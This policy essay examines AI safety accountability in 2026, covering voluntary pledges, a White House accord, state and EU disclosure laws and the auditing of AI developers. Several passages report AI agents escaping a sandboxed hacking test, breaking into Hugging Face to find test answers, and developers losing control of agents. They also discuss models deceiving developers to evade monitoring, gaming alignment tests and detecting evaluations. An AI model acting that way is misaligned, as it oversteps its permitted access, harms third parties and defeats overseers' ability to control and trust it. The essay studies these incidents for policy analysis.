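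Other companies have also relied on definitions. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". That may have been consistent with the July 2023 commitments, which covered only models more powerful than any then available. Google could not make the same argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it had advertised the model as beating competitors on industry benchmarks.

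### When a company rewrites its own promise

A promise in a safety framework is even easier to escape, because the company that made it can rewrite it. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause scaling its models or delay releasing them whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. The February 2026 version dropped this as a general rule. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe.

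OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version replaced this limit with a requirement for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and reduce the benefit of its own safeguards. It promised to announce any adjustment and to remain more protective than the other developer.

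The companies' reasoning has some merit, since a pause by one developer may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a promise to be careful is most useful when rivals are not being careful, because that is when caution puts a company at the greatest disadvantage. The new versions give the companies more freedom in that situation. Both companies did publish the changes, so outsiders could at least compare the old wording with the new.

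### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to it (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, 2026).

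The text is less than 400 words long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four steps it asks of each company:

- **Internal controls:** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team:** check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
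- **An external auditor:** have an independent organisation assess whether the controls work.
- **A board committee:** have independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) points out that they were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to.

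The accord is not law and has no penalties for companies that ignore it, though Trump called it "morally binding". New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) quotes the French lawyer Eric Barbry, who asked who would punish companies that failed to comply. He thought the audit was the accord's most powerful tool but would not prevent incidents. Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

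The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table is based on the list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of models | 31 December 2026 |
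| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish the external audit | None |

A company could meet every deadline even if no auditor had finished examining anything. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves, and the board meeting is only a goal. The four steps don't include publishing the auditor's findings, and they call for an "independent" auditor without specifying whether that rules out ties to the company.

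### Why such promises are weak

The 2023 commitments were weak on all three parts of accountability: explanation, judgement and consequences. They required companies to report on their models but not on whether they had kept the commitments, so Wang and colleagues had to search hundreds of documents to find out. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it. Critics could then check specific claims, but companies would still not have to answer their questions.

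The Gemini case shows that a forum without formal powers can do little. The lawmakers could judge Google's conduct and embarrass the company, but their letter could not force it to name its testers or penalize it for the delay. Bad publicity is a real consequence, but it depends on reporters noticing a missing document and on the company caring about the coverage.

The 2026 accord is stronger on the first two parts. Board committees are to receive regular reports, and the government's task force has already met the companies to discuss compliance. In October the task force also told developers to report incidents and warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the accord created no new legal requirements, so the task force cannot use it to fine companies or order them to hand over records.

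The public is less involved in the process. If Larkspur, the invented developer, had signed the accord, its auditor might have found the missing twelfth test and told the board. The directors could then have ordered the managers to fix the safeguards. But if they hadn't, none of the four steps would have required anyone to warn the hospital.

### Why companies make them anyway

Companies make promises partly to reassure people. The accord came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and five weeks before US midterm elections in which opposition to data centres was an issue. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump, tech executives release 'morally binding' accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "a form of protection". Reassurance can be justified if a company changes its conduct, but Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise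 can create the illusion of action when nothing has changed.

Promises may also help companies avoid stricter rules. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, raised concerns with Trump about a proposed national AI regulator. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) reports that he argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to abandon the plan. About six weeks later, he became the main author of the accord. Gold's *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (2026) first reported his role, and *Politico* then confirmed it.

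The sequence does not prove that he wrote the accord to prevent regulation. He told reporters that it was a start, not the only thing the companies would ever do, and the text allows for its steps to become law later. But The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* (2026) describes how proposals for compulsory reviews repeatedly became voluntary after officials had contact with the industry. Even the two options for a regulator that remained in early September relied on the industry. One was a body that the companies would fund, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers, and the other was a voluntary ratings scheme like Hollywood's.

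A third motive is to coordinate with rivals. Suppose Larkspur and its only competitor could each spend an extra month testing their next model. If both did, each would gain $10 million, because an accident would hurt the whole industry. If only one did, it would lose $40 million in sales to the other. If neither did, neither would gain or lose anything.

Both companies would be better off if they both kept a promise to wait. But if Larkspur expected its competitor to wait, it could make $40 million by going ahead, rather than $10 million by waiting. It would keep its promise only if breaking it cost more than $30 million in fines, lost customers or damage to its reputation, and it would face those losses only if somebody noticed the breach. An accord without penalties or published findings may therefore fail when the companies need it most, even if all of them wanted it to work.

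Companies can coordinate more easily when they have little to gain from breaking a shared commitment. Labelling AI-generated images, the best-kept of the 2023 commitments, may be an example, since a common standard is more useful to everyone than several competing ones and labelling does not delay the next model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, has published technical guidance partly to help companies meet their voluntary commitments. Its six members had the six highest scores in the study, though membership may not be the reason.

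### What voluntary promises are good for

The best argument for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly. Zuckerberg got the idea for the accord from a conversation at a state dinner the week before the signing, and the first deadlines followed about nine weeks later. Governments find binding rules harder to agree on. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, but the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia did not join them. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods before a legislature settles on one, and follow the same practice in countries with different laws.

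Promises also give critics a public standard for judging companies. Because of the Seoul commitments, the British lawmakers could say that Google had agreed to explain the role of outside testers and had not done so, rather than only that it should have published its report sooner. Barbry similarly said of the accord that companies cannot simply ignore such codes when calls for regulation are growing.

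A broken promise can also strengthen the case for a law. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to create transparency rules that companies "can't shirk". Lawmakers can take the content of those rules from voluntary promises. The accord's provisions on internal controls and outside auditors resemble parts of draft state and federal rules, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). At Seoul, companies volunteered to publish safety frameworks, and California now requires large developers to do so by law.

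## What do disclosure laws require, and do they work?

Disclosure laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest AI developers to publish some safety information and to tell officials about serious incidents. These laws turn several voluntary promises into legal duties, but they let companies choose most of what their safety documents contain. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in 2026, and it did not cover the year's best-known AI accident. There is little evidence so far that any of these laws has made developers act more safely.

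### From "trust but verify" to SB 53

California's law came after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, undergo yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill.

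Newsom also asked a group of AI researchers and policy experts for advice. They published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 and based it on "trust but verify". Because companies have most of the expertise, the state would trust them to design their own safety practices, and somebody independent would check their claims.

In July 2025, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to put the group's recommendations into law, as his office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A California Assembly analysis that month called the bill "a light-touch approach". Companies would have to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but the state would not set standards for doing so.

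Lawmakers changed the bill again before Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. They broadened the definition of a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage in the July version to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. But they also removed the requirement that companies publish risk assessments of their internal models, according to the California Assembly's September analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and traded away provisions on safety and liability.

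The final law kept more of the "trust" half of the principle than the "verify" half. It requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

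### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, have the most duties. Under the signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, these large developers must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year
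- publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury
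- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they are following their framework

The law's most important change is that companies must now follow their own frameworks. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework faced mainly embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. The company can still weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

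SB 53 also makes two earlier excuses harder to use. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, but SB 53 defines frontier models by how much computing power was used to train them. Google called its release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, but SB 53 requires the report by the time a company makes a model available to third parties. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, so a company might still claim this exemption for an "experimental" release, but the claim would be hard to defend for a free product open to everyone.

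The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is far less than the $30 million that a company in the earlier example gained by breaking its promise to delay a model. Developers below the threshold have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also has a large gap, because it covers cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The attacker who used the invented company Larkspur's model was human, so the failed twelfth test would not have counted as evidence of a catastrophic risk, and Larkspur could lawfully have left it out. But if Larkspur's own framework had promised to publish every such test, the Attorney General could have sued it for breaking that promise.

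### How the other laws compare

The New York and Illinois laws use the same core template as California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York adopted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and later amended it to be closer to SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

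The EU's AI Act covers more companies than California's law. Every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market has some duties, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" have more. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice, but companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act.

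| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each major model | Same as California | Same as California | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
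| What only officials get | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same as California, but with incident reports also going to the Attorney General | Technical documentation on request, incident reports and, under the code, full safety documents |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
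| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | Separate limits for first and repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Officials responsible | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | European Commission, through its AI Office |
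| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

The largest difference among the states is that Illinois will require an independent organisation to audit large developers every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this duty starts only on 1 January 2028. Illinois also gives companies far less time to report an incident than California does. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says the reports go to the emergency management agency and also directly to the Attorney General, who can sue.

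Europe can impose much larger penalties, up to 3% of annual revenue. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. But the European public is entitled to less safety information, because the Act itself requires companies to publish only a summary of their training data. Under the code, companies give the AI Office their full frameworks and model reports, and publish summaries of them only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

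European enforcement has barely begun. The European Commission gained the power to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models and fine them on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. As of early December, it does not seem to have announced any fines against them. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules.

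### The first year of SB 53

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer and colleagues to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice. It describes SB 53's purpose as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. Ten months after the law took effect, California still had to settle which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step", but conclude that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

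Several people involved have a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, helped lead the California expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one adviser has moved to OpenAI.

SB 53 has had little effect on whether companies publish frameworks, because most of the leading American developers already had one. In the text of the law, the legislature described publishing them as an established practice and said the problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting. The frameworks still differ, because the law lists ten subjects they must address but sets no minimum for any of them. *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026), from Stanford Law School, compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

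Companies also often revise their safety frameworks without making clear what changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He then compared each revision with the company's own account of it, such as a changelog or announcement. He counted a change as disclosed only if the account made clear that the commitment had changed and whether it had become stronger or weaker. By that standard, companies failed to disclose 64% of the material changes. They failed to disclose 30% even when Zhu gave credit for naming the general type of commitment.

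About three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70% of weakened commitments out of their accounts of the revisions, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Developers also changed the text of nine documents while keeping the same web address or version label, so two people could have different versions of what appeared to be the same document.

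These figures have limits. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed about a third of its decisions, and no other person coded the documents independently. Some of the revisions also came before SB 53 took effect, so the figures do not measure how well companies comply with it. But they reveal a weakness in the law. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change but does not require it to list what it changed. Larkspur could explain at length why it had modernised its framework without mentioning that it no longer tested for attacks on hospitals. Zhu recommends requiring a list of changes. A version with the changes marked would be even better, and Anthropic already publishes one when it revises its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

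Anthropic has been less open with its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that closely follows the wording of SB 53. Anthropic lists the changes in each of the four versions it issued between December 2025 and July 2026, but it has removed the first three from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

The public knows even less about what companies have told the state. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents that leaves out the companies' names. The first is due on 1 January 2027.

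No company seems to have paid a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its safety practices on 16 November, but relied mainly on older laws. The suit alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office had investigated the company and subpoenaed it for information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If so, an official who could demand answers learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

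### The break-in at Hugging Face

The suit centres on a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little human direction, had breached its security. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were built on two of its models, one of them unreleased. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Apparently without being told to, the agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test.

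Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody was physically hurt, but a company that had no part in the test bore the consequences, and the public could not have known that one of the models existed.

Companies have to report four kinds of critical safety incident under SB 53:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
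- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The first three did not apply because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth might have applied, but each part of it is disputable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but it is unclear whether they hid what they were doing or just used every available means to complete the task. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the hardest part to satisfy is the requirement that the incident demonstrate a materially greater catastrophic risk. They conclude that OpenAI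 arguably did not have to report the incident. Pho reports that the state also decided the break-in did not meet the threshold.

The New York and Illinois laws define a critical safety incident in the same way, so they would not have solved the problem even if they had been in force. Under this definition, a company only has to report an incident if it knows how dangerous the incident is, although the report is supposed to help officials find that out. Arnold and Llerena propose that companies should instead have to report incidents that are likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and security failures could all qualify, even if they caused no harm.

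A report to California would have revealed little anyway, because it needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. OpenAI would not have had to explain how secure the test environment was, how long it took to notice the escape or whether there had been earlier warnings. To learn those details, officials would need the power to investigate.

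The European duty may cover more incidents of this kind, since the code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could still go unreported unless regulators interpret the duty in light of its purpose. LawAI gives two further examples of the danger of underreporting: an incident involving RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

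#### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it became law. On 21 August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

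OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in but would probably exclude an escape that affected only the developer's own systems. Such an escape can be an early warning of a worse one, and the July incident also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

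Newsom's administration went much further. In November it recommended that the state, rather than each company, set baseline safety standards, and that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout a model's development. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that companies would report more kinds of incident, and that the state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

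On 7 December 2026, lawmakers introduced AB 1, which would make SB 53 stricter. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, place evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement. Bonta supports the bill, but it still has to pass the legislature.

### Does compulsory disclosure change conduct?

The best-known evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a card with their latest hygiene inspection grade. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores improved, customers paid more attention to hygiene and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. The study became standard evidence in arguments for disclosure laws.

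In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the fall in illness using more hospital records and a separate set of illness reports, and the result did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades appeared, so illness there was likely to fall afterwards anyway. When they applied the same method to other southern counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit.

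The effect of AI disclosure laws will be similarly hard to measure. Many AI incidents came to light in the summer of 2026. If there are fewer in 2027, supporters may credit the new laws even if companies would have tightened their security anyway. The restaurant researchers could at least compare Los Angeles with other counties, but the AI laws cover mostly the same few companies, so there is no good comparison group.

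Hygiene grades also had several advantages over AI safety documents. Official inspectors awarded them, every restaurant used the same scale, and customers saw them at the door. Under SB 53, the company assesses itself, chooses its own standards and publishes a long document that few customers will read. If grades did not clearly reduce illness under those favourable conditions, there is little reason to expect that publishing safety frameworks will by itself prevent harm.

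California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, shows how a company can publish something without telling people much. The law took effect in January 2026, and Shen and colleagues examined the first responses. OpenAI posted a short document listing broad categories, such as publicly available data and data from partners. Google issued a brief, similarly vague statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to search, but acknowledged that its training data might include copyrighted material and consumer information. A writer could not tell from either document whether a particular book was in the data.

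SB 53 could fail in all three ways that Shen and colleagues describe. A summary can omit a failed test, officials may be unable to check the summary, and it might not lead anyone to act. A more detailed rule would help only with the first problem.

Disclosure can still change conduct through the courts, even if customers never read the documents. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about safety and requires companies to keep the unredacted text of their documents for five years. The Attorney General can compare what a company published with what it knew. A manager who expects this has a reason to be accurate, and perhaps to fix a problem rather than describe it. The laws are therefore more useful than the restaurant evidence alone suggests, but only if somebody investigates and the penalty is large enough to deter companies.

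In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group, John Bailey also argues for starting with mandatory disclosure, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The Hugging Face case partly supports him. Lawmakers learned within a year what SB 53 had missed, and they could have locked in worse mistakes by prescribing particular tests. But they learned it from voluntary disclosures by Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from a report the law required.

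### Objections to disclosure laws

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics argue that these laws burden developers and could slow innovation. The cost of complying with SB 53 is probably modest for the companies it affects most, because they have revenues above $500 million, most already published frameworks, and the law accepts a system card as the required report. Stricter rules would cost more, especially if companies had to investigate and report many minor incidents. To reduce this cost, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies send a simple notice first and a fuller account later, and asking for regular reports rather than a separate one for each model.

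SB 53 also leaves companies largely free to avoid bad news by not looking for it. It requires developers to summarise any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but sets no minimum for how thorough the assessment must be. Arnold and Llerena would therefore combine the duty to report with minimum requirements for the assessment.

Security is a stronger objection to publishing information than to reporting it to the government. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, provided they describe and justify each redaction. It also keeps the most sensitive reports confidential. These provisions address most of the security concern, but they give companies considerable room to withhold embarrassing facts and can keep information from officials who need it. SB 53 allows the state to share incident reports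 with the federal government, but does not similarly authorize it to share summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models, even though those summaries may matter more to national security.

A common complaint is that state rules conflict. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state laws. A company will soon have 15 days to report an incident in California but 72 hours in Illinois, and only Illinois will require an audit. But the three state laws share their main definitions and thresholds, so a company can meet the strictest deadline everywhere and use largely the same documents. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework.

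The current state laws exempt companies below a revenue threshold from the most expensive duties. Some critics also suspect that large companies favour regulation because it hurts smaller rivals, but the exemption makes this unlikely for these laws. Mowshowitz similarly argues that AB 1's main restrictions would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. However, the exemption means that a well-funded startup with little revenue could train a model as dangerous as any of its rivals' without publishing a safety framework.

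### Will Congress replace the state laws?

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to make comparable disclosures. Congress could pass one and also pre-empt, or override, the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

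A year later, Congress still seemed unable to agree on rules that would balance safety and innovation (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). State politicians have used this to justify acting themselves. Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to, according to the Springfield Business Journal.

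A federal law would have clear advantages, because it could apply one definition and one deadline across the country, and federal agencies have more expertise in national security than a state emergency office. Under SB 53, California can already let companies meet its incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

The risk is that Congress would adopt a weak standard and prohibit states from going further. Newsom wants any federal law based on California's framework to let states set stricter rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as the national standard because it lacks verification. If Congress adopted SB 53 as that standard and pre-empted stricter state rules before 2028, it would cancel the Illinois audits before the first one took place.

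## Who can check whether a company is telling the truth?

Outside auditors, independent researchers and a company's own employees can each check some of what it says, but the company controls most of what they need. Even SB 53 does not require outsiders to examine the evidence behind a company's safety claims. The three groups differ in what they can see and how much of it they can share.

| | What they need | Who controls it | What reaches the public |
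|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Internal records, unreleased models and interviews with staff | The company, unless a law requires the audit | A conclusion, with as much of the evidence as the company allows |
| Independent researchers | An account, or a copy of the model's weights | The company, through its terms of service and its power to close accounts | Everything they choose to publish, but mostly about released models |
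| Employees | Documents and conversations they already have through their jobs | The company, through confidentiality agreements and its power to dismiss them | Little, unless they speak publicly or an official acts on what they report |

### Why it matters who hires the auditor

Some evidence about an AI system is too sensitive to publish, such as a working method for defeating its safeguards. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) presents audits as a middle way between secrecy and full disclosure. The auditor reads the sensitive material and gives everyone else a verdict, but this helps only if the auditor has good reasons to be honest.

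In most industries, the company chooses its auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Suppose Larkspur, the invented developer, is considering two audit firms that charge the same fee. One insists on seeing every safety test a client has run, while the other accepts whatever list the client provides. Larkspur's managers would rather not discuss the failed twelfth test, so they hire the second firm. The stricter firm has lost a customer, even though nobody offered a bribe and the audit report may contain no false statements. If this keeps happening, the stricter firm will have to relax its methods or find other work.

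### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to fix this conflict of interest comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions in three seasons and report to the regulator.

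The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules already looked strict. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams had to be recertified every two years, and it could lose its licence for an inaccurate report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at the textile factories that made up most of the sample. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

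The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a new system, which changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
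- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit, and many of these false readings were only just below it. The new system reduced such false readings by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and their reports were more accurate under the new one. The auditors were already able to report accurately, and did so more often when they had a financial incentive.

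Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeating the measurements does little good if a plant can hire a more lenient auditor next year, and assigning auditors does little good unless the fee covers the measurements. They also caution that their results may not apply to other industries.

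### Which parts would work for AI

Paying auditors from a central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A government could charge every large developer a fee and use the money to pay the auditors, so their income would not depend on pleasing the companies they examine.

Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of qualified firms. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI model, and one that understands biological weapons may know little about computer security. A regulator, rather than the company, could still choose an auditor suited to the risk in question and decide how long it serves.

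A second auditor can repeat the first one's work only if both can measure the same thing in the same way. Two engineers who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. A second AI evaluator could likewise rerun a standard test, attack the same safeguards or inspect the same security logs, if the company had kept that version of the model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights, which most leading developers do not release.

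Many of the most important questions have no agreed measurement. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the discussion of auditing assumes more than the science can yet support. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. If two auditors disagreed about that risk, nobody could tell which of them deserved the accuracy bonus.

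In Gujarat, plant operators knew when the auditor would visit, so they could run their equipment more cleanly that day. AI developers could prepare for an audit too. Surprise visits would address that problem, but not the increasing ability of AI models to detect when someone is testing them.

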